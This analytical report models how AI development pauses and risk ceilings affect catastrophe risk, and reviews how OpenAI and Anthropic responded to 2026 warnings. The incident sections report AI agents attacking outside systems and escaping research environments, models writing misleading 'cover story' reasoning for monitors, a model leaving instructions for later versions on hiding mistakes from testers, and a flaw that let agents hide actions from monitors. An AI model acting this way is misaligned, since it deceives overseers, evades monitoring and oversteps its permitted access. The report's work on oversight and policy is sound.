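| Limit on risk | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | Needs accurate assessors and a government that won't abuse its power |

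The project calls a risk limit of 1 percent a month enormously high. For comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. In August the project still considered a well-run risk limit the best of the four, because companies could then go faster whenever they could show it was safe. By December it no longer thought this was the right method for now. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, prefers a cap on the computing power that companies spend on AI research.

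Lifland also estimates how much each of Amodei's measures would delay dangerous capabilities. A 60- to 90-day wait before using new models for research would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. Postponing a pretraining run by six weeks, as Anthropic has done, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues, though Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the delay. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, but they suggest that the length of a pause is a poor guide to how much time it gains.

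### A ceiling on risk and a deadline

Gan's model asks whether a regulator can limit both the danger and the delay. At any moment, the hazard is:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

F is capability, h(F) is the state hazard of a model with capability F, and k(F) is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves the hazard. If the hazards over a period add up to H, the probability of catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−H).

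The numbers come from the AI Futures Project, which assumed, as an example, that the 18-month period would carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, or an H of 1.386. Other estimates are much lower. Gan cites forecasters who put the chance of misaligned takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent.

The regulator promises that the hazard will never exceed about 0.049 a month, or 1.6 percent for each of three companies, and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times that ceiling, so researchers must halve it 5.8 times. If a developer put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole task 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, but the developer also needs some of its computing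 power to build the models. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

One policy that can keep them is to learn first and develop afterwards. For 12 months the developer does nothing but safety research on the model it has. It then follows the original development schedule a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so it can keep to that schedule with an eighth of the total, where it would have needed half before, and safety research takes the rest. This works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At exactly that level the policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. (The comparison understates the gain. By Gan's formulas, going at full speed with such weak safety research would carry a risk of roughly 88 percent.)

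Averaged over five years, a pause would make customers lose 13 percent of the value they would otherwise get, but they would get nothing for the first 30 months. Few companies could survive that period without outside support, and the model doesn't include their finances.

The ceiling alone gives much weaker protection than the 8 percent figure suggests. A developer that stayed exactly at the limit for 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than at full speed. The 8 percent figure comes from a policy that keeps the developer far below the limit most of the time.

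### What a year's pause buys

Gan also derives a rule for a single pause. Let A be the cumulative hazard still ahead, w the monthly hazard of standing still, and m the safety knowledge that a month of pause adds. If the developer afterwards follows the same path it would have taken anyway, a pause of D months changes cumulative hazard by:

ΔH = −[(1 − e^(−m × D)) / m] × (m × A − w)

The second bracket shows whether the pause helps. A month of research removes a fraction m of the hazard ahead, and the month itself adds w. The first bracket is the length of the pause in effective months, which is less than D because the hazard during the pause falls as knowledge grows.

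For a 12-month pause at the start, A is 1.386, w is 0.00235 and m is 0.0861. The first month reduces cumulative hazard by 0.117, and the full 12 months reduce it by 7.48 times as much, or 0.875. Cumulative hazard falls from 1.386 to 0.511, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent.

This result reproduces a guess by the AI Futures Project that its risk limit would reduce the danger to around 40 percent. Gan treated that regime as a 12-month pause and chose the value of m that gives the same figure. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is at reducing the risk of catastrophe. With half the assumed productivity, the same formula leaves a 57 percent risk after the pause, and with double it leaves 17 percent. With zero productivity, the risk rises slightly, to 75.7 percent.

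The benefit of a pause also depends on the starting risk. If that risk is 10 percent and the pause removes the same share of the hazard, the risk falls to 3.8 percent. The same delay then reduces the risk by about 6 percentage points instead of 35.

A month's pause helps less later in the period, because less hazard lies ahead and the model in use is more dangerous. With the usual amount of safety research, a pause stops helping at month 15.9. That limit moves to month 16.7 if the developer shifts the computing power it had used for capability research into safety research, and to month 14.8 if it uses all its computing power to serve customers, as in the AI Futures Project's first option.

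### If safety research is weak, or improves with the models

Some conclusions reverse if safety research is less productive than Gan assumes. The table shows the percentage-point change in the probability of catastrophe compared with full speed. It holds the full-speed risk at 75 percent in every column and sets each rule so that it would cause about a year's delay at the productivity Gan assumes.

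| Rule | Assumed productivity | A quarter of it | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of computing power | −58.6 | −15.3 | +5.4 |
| Early 12-month pause for safety research | −54.8 | −20.5 | −4.9 |
| Older models for AI research | −6.8 | +12.1 | +16.8 |
| Ceiling on hazard | −10.5 | +20.1 | Development never finishes |

The ceiling does badly when research is weak because the developer has to slow down for years, and a low hazard over years can add up to more risk than a high hazard over months. If research is a quarter as productive as assumed, the ceiling delays the developer by 52 months. The comparison with full speed depends partly on holding the full-speed risk at 75 percent. If weaker research also made full speed more dangerous, the ceiling would lower the risk from 93.5 to 88.1 percent at half the assumed productivity. The delay would still be nearly 33 months, and a rival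 would have caught up long before it ended.

An early pause helps even when the research achieves nothing, because computing power keeps growing during the pause. The developer later passes through the dangerous stages faster and spends less time exposed at each. Gan assumes that taking a step quickly doesn't make it more dangerous. If haste makes mistakes more likely, the result could reverse. The AI Futures Project, like Bostrom, worries about a sudden jump in capability when a restriction ends.

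In Gan's scenario, the best time to start a 12-month pause is immediately, even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period. Research might become more productive as models improve, as Bostrom expects, which seems to favour building first and pausing later. But waiting is clearly better only if productivity triples and half of what researchers learn from early models stops applying to later ones. The best start is then month 9.2, and the pause lowers the risk by 47.9 points instead of 44.8. This is a small advantage for a plan that relies on a developer stopping at the right moment nine months from now.

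The regulator's ceiling restricts the choice further. In that last case, no 12-month pause satisfies the original ceiling. If the ceiling were three times as high, only 12-month pauses starting between months 13.5 and 15.8 would satisfy it.

### Protection and evidence

Gan's model measures how much safer a pause makes later AI models. It includes no test results that might change the regulator's plan, because the regulator commits to a rule beforehand. In Carlsmith's terms, Gan's model measures the value of safety progress, while most of the two-generation example measures the value of risk evaluation.

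A pause can both provide evidence about scheming and make it less likely. Suppose a pause allows time for the study from the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, and for safety work that makes generation 2 less likely to scheme.

| Probability that generation 2 schemes | Value of the pause without the study | Value with the study | Added by the study |
|---|---|---|---|
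| 10% (no safety progress) | 0 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 6% | 0.058 | 0.292 | 0.234 |
| 2% | 0.486 | 0.517 | 0.031 |

In the middle row, the study and the safety work together are worth more than twice the sum of their separate values. Either the safety work or a negative study result alone only just justifies a release with safeguards, but together they justify it by a comfortable margin. In the last row, the safety work has removed most of the danger, so there is less for the study to find. A developer that is far from confident in its models therefore gains most by doing both, provided that the safety work doesn't simply teach the model to pass the study.

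Evidence about the productivity of safety research would also be valuable. A regulator that can rule out only a productivity below 0.69 of Gan's figure has to accept the policy that gives up 13 percent of five-year value and spends 12 months on learning. If it could rule out anything below the full figure, a policy with 7.5 months of learning would be enough, and would give up 4.1 percent. This shorter policy also leaves a risk of 8 percent at that productivity. To gather this evidence, researchers would have to show how much a given method reduces dangerous behaviour in one generation and how much of that protection survives in the next.

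### The argument over a year or two

Amodei supports slowing down because he thinks researchers could now use the extra time well. He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of that period were too weak to deceive people or act coherently. He compares studying them to prevent misbehaviour to running experiments on bacteria to understand human psychology. He considers today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight", and thinks that spending an extra year or two on making models safe before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for more careful operations, alignment with human values, research into models' internal workings, and more testing.

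Two developments persuaded him. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. He still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He says authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, and he believes that people can build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei gives no reason for that belief.

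Critics doubt that everyone would slow down or that the extra time would achieve much. If only careful companies slow down, less careful ones will build the most capable models, and the public will lose some benefits and gain little protection. Google's autumn releases show that rivals don't necessarily wait. Governments were also unwilling at first. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold China back. The two countries have since taken steps towards a hotline for AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but these steps are far from an agreement on the pace of development.

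Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, raises a different objection in remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker: a regulator that can stop AI development becomes a single point of failure, and Amodei doesn't explain how to keep its officials honest. He adds that rules only large companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from competition. The AI Futures Project partly agrees, warning that a hostile government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it disliked. Minimum shares of computing power would be harder to abuse because they would apply equally to every leading company.

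Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a company has slowed down. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for its next pretraining run or will see when the run begins. Evaluators inside the company could check, but thezvi says companies have not yet given evaluators the full access they were promised.

Competition with China is a weaker objection to a short slowdown than to a long one. The AI Futures Project argues that US companies can't yet protect their models from foreign governments, so racing ahead might only give China a powerful model to steal. US companies could also speed up again if China came close. But the US could slow down alone for only about a year before losing its lead, and that would still leave a large risk if safety research is weak.

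Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead, so he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China. His group recommends an international deal, described in Axios' *First look* (2026), for a verified slowdown that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. The group would resume development only if those talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

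## Whether developers act on what the indicators show

A slower schedule or a better test reduces the danger only if developers change their plans when the evidence is worrying. In the two-generation example, consulting the indicator was better than pausing generation 2 only if the developer paused after at least 69 percent of positive results. This response probability, c, has so far been an assumption. OpenAI and Anthropic both received serious warnings about their own models in the second half of 2026, and their decisions give some evidence about c.

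### The record from July to November 2026

| Warning | Who noticed | Decision | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| July: OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test | OpenAI, after the attack | Pause reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run |
| 7 August: OpenAI's Astra model might have critical cyber abilities | OpenAI's testers | Delay parts of Astra's development and release | Until about 1 September |
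| 20 September: a model in training gained limited internet access | OpenAI's monitor | Pause training and evaluation of the most capable models | 11 days |
| Late September: GPT-6.1 Astra failed alignment tests | OpenAI's testers | Call off the October release | Still in force on 18 November |
| November: staff feared that new models were too unsafe to release | Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic | None announced | – |

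OpenAI used its August pause to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It held back its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted a large run on 28 August, once new safety requirements were in place, and was still holding back some smaller experiments. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller-scale training, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause. Experts told Fortune that investigating the attack had probably cost OpenAI $4 million to $15 million in computing power.

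Test results led OpenAI to slow the development of its Astra model. It announced the decision on 7 August and informed the White House. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra did have critical abilities and that its safeguards were now good enough for release.

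The September incident came 23 days after the large run restarted. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, dates it to 20 September. During the pause that followed, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before resuming training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The public learned of the restart on 23 October.

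The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the groups that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the repairs.

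OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the one most closely related to scheming. The model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026). A developer worried about scheming would count this as bad news, although dishonesty alone is not scheming. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still listed the model as held back seven weeks later.

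Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had breached three outside organisations during tests. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It later postponed the pretraining run mentioned above.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen sources to describe a wider debate inside both companies. Some people wanted to keep future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones, but neither company had announced that it would do either. Some sources said that the most advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading "cover story" reasoning for their monitors. This would be the strongest evidence of scheming in the record,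 but the sources were anonymous and gave no rates from which an outsider could calculate a likelihood ratio.

Staff still use a model that is kept internal, so keeping it internal is also not the same as pausing. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." IT之家 notes that OpenAI's staff can give internal models access to the wider internet, company messages, code and infrastructure. A scheming model would have fewer users inside the company than after a public release, but better access to the systems meant to control it.

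### What the companies had promised

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Version 3.0 dropped that promise. Axios reports that Anthropic's explanation concerned a single developer pausing to put safety measures in place. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Since the leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart, a promise that depends on a significant lead will seldom bind any of them. The new version relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, which explain Anthropic's reasoning but leave it free to choose its response.

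OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* still sets fixed responses to dangerous capabilities. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches the "High" level of such a capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a model at the "Critical" level, OpenAI also needs such safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, the company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

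These thresholds concern what a model can do, and misalignment is considered only after a model crosses one. Once OpenAI had rated Astra as Critical, for example, it had to guard against the model acting without permission as well as against people misusing it. A less capable model would not cross any of the thresholds, even if it showed clear signs of scheming. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the EU's AI Act, uses legal thresholds for computing power, which don't test for scheming either.

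OpenAI's misalignment reports do cover covert conduct, and they exist because outsiders found some that the company had not disclosed. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, described about 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had left on a dormant German wiki. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reports that the company then wrote that it was past time to set standards for sharing such incidents.

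The law did not clearly require OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, a European code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen for other serious harm, but they report to the authorities, not the public. The incident also did not fit any of the code's categories well.

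OpenAI published its first six reports in mid-September, and Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* summarises them. In one, a model invented earnings figures and presented them as coming from a legitimate source. In another, which comes closer to scheming, GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly added instructions during its training for later iterations of itself on how to hide mistakes or unusual behaviour from testers. OpenAI had already released this model when it published the report. If the company knew about the instructions before the release, it went ahead despite a fairly direct warning, though it may have corrected the behaviour first. If it found them only afterwards, they could not have affected its decision.

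A misalignment report commits OpenAI only to telling people what happened. OpenAI went further on 28 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument about a system's risk. OpenAI called this an aspiration at the time, but by 18 November it said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to each new stage of use. The Safety Advisory Group and the board committee "may" take part in these decisions.

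OpenAI's most definite rule applies to individual training runs and tests. If its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is close to the stopping rule that supporters of precommitment want, since it specifies the indicator, sets a deadline and makes stopping the default.

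OpenAI has also built a way to enforce such decisions. In *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, the Russian news site The Insider describes a central system that can stop a research task within 35 seconds. A monitor can itself trigger the stop. If the central system fails, all requests from frontier research are blocked until it works again.

| Commitment | Does it cover scheming? | Response it fixes | Who checks |
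|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier pledge | Indirectly, through loss of control | Pause training | No longer applies |
| Anthropic's policy 3.0 | Its risk reports discuss related evidence | No unconditional pause | Anthropic, with outside evaluators promised |
| Preparedness Framework | Only after a capability threshold | Add safeguards before release or during development | OpenAI's advisory group, leadership and board committee |
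| Misalignment reports | Yes, when incidents involve concealment | Publish | OpenAI; outsiders can read the reports |
| Safety cases | Yes, as part of the evidence on alignment | Review before the next stage | OpenAI, sometimes including its board committee |
| 30-minute rule | Attempts to defeat safeguards | Pause one activity | OpenAI's safety, security and research teams |

### Outside assessors

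Most of the checking in the table is internal. OpenAI partly addressed this on 16 November by signing agreements with four outside groups. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, Transluce will examine its alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training. Apollo Research, whose task is most closely related to scheming, will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether the safeguards would detect it.

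In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training rewarded subversion, whether strong tests bring it out, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable.

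Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that outside assessors would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have a narrow scope. She said that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

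thezvi makes a more important objection for the purpose of estimating c. None of the four groups will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. A group could show that a model had attempted subversion, and OpenAI would still decide whether to change its plans.

### Did the evidence change the decisions?

The strongest reason to think that developers respond is that they sometimes acted before a public scandal. Tests led OpenAI to delay Astra and to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, and its own monitor detected the September incident. Responding also took resources and time. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covered, and said that its security work had delayed frontier research. It cancelled a release a few days before the month planned for it, which a company that cared only about speed would be unlikely to do.

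The responses also became more systematic. Before July, OpenAI did not monitor all training runs in which models could use tools. By mid-November it monitored frontier models in most internal and external settings and kept frontier training off the live internet. A developer that learns from its failures in this way may act sooner on the next warning.

Critics can draw a different conclusion from the same months. The July pause followed an attack on another company, not a test result. OpenAI disclosed the wiki episode only after outsiders had described it. It announced its two-week pause after it had ended, and disclosed the October restart more than three weeks late. Apart from the delay to Astra, for which the Preparedness Framework had set out a response, the company seems to have decided what to do after it saw the evidence. Outsiders had no prior commitment from which they could tell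 that it would pause for two weeks in August or for 11 days in September, or what would have extended either pause.

Even the two decisions that tests prompted have limited bearing on scheming. Astra crossed a threshold for cyber ability, which is fairly easy to show because a model either breaks into a protected system or does not. GPT-6.1 Astra openly failed alignment tests. A competent schemer would try to avoid both kinds of result, and a developer might react differently to an ambiguous result.

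The pauses were long enough to repair infrastructure. In September, after the agents found ways to leave their environments and communicate with one another, OpenAI used what it learned to fix software and tighten restrictions. But eleven days was much less useful for finding out whether a model schemes, and is far short of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes. In terms of the running example, the pauses mainly reduced L and did less to change the probability of scheming.

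Reducing L is valuable in itself, and OpenAI also strengthened its alignment training in August. But it had said it was holding back its largest run to gather more evidence of alignment, and neither *Pacing model development* nor *Path to Astra* states how much evidence would be enough. In the running example, the probability of scheming is 40 percent after a positive result. The developer would then need three independent negative readings to bring it below the 6.5 percent threshold for release with safeguards, since two would leave it at 11.6 percent.

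### Why the record cannot fix c

OpenAI restricted training or use after five known warnings, including one about the long-running model whose internal use it suspended earlier. These cases suggest that c is high, but they don't establish that it is close to 100 percent. For an observer who initially considers every value of c equally likely, five independent cases like these would raise the probability that c is above 69 percent from 31 to 89 percent.

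The five decisions weren't independent, because one company made them all within a few months. The delay to Astra overlapped with the response to the Hugging Face attack, and everything after July happened under unusual public and legal pressure. The cases also involve different indicators. If only the GPT-6.1 Astra decision counts as a response to an alignment test, the observer has one case, and the probability that c is above 69 percent rises only to 53 percent.

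Outsiders are also more likely to hear about warnings that led to a pause than about those that did not. If OpenAI had ignored three other warnings of similar weight, it would have responded to five out of eight, or 62.5 percent, and using the indicator would have been worse than pausing generation 2. The number of warnings also depends on what counts as one, so nobody can calculate c without first agreeing on what a positive result is. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI, describing the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Five responses to 80 warnings would be about 6 percent, but that figure is too pessimistic, since one pause can respond to many incidents and some incidents may not justify a pause.

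In the example, pausing meant withholding generation 2 altogether. A developer that pauses for two weeks and then continues with the same beliefs takes the same risk later. If a developer pauses after 90 percent of positive results but resumes without adequate evidence in a quarter of those cases, it gives the full response to only 67.5 percent of positive results, just below the break-even point.

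Finally, c probably falls as a developer stands to lose more by stopping. Through its known decisions, OpenAI lost weeks of training and postponed one release. None of them required it to give up a generation of models while a rival went ahead, and Anthropic's revised policy suggests that this is when a company is least willing to stop. Employees told Mills that they feared executives would put profits first. Both companies answered that they were prepared to go more slowly, and Anthropic's spokesperson said it might hold back "even when it costs us". The 2026 record is good evidence that a developer will stop briefly after an obvious failure that engineers can repair, but it provides very little evidence about how a developer would respond to an uncertain sign of scheming that would take a year to resolve.

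Better evidence would link each test result to the decision that followed, including the results that changed nothing. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It is to include information on how test results affect release decisions. thezvi notes that in the first assessment, Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI keeps internal. If the second has the same restriction, its published results could leave out the warnings that stopped a release.
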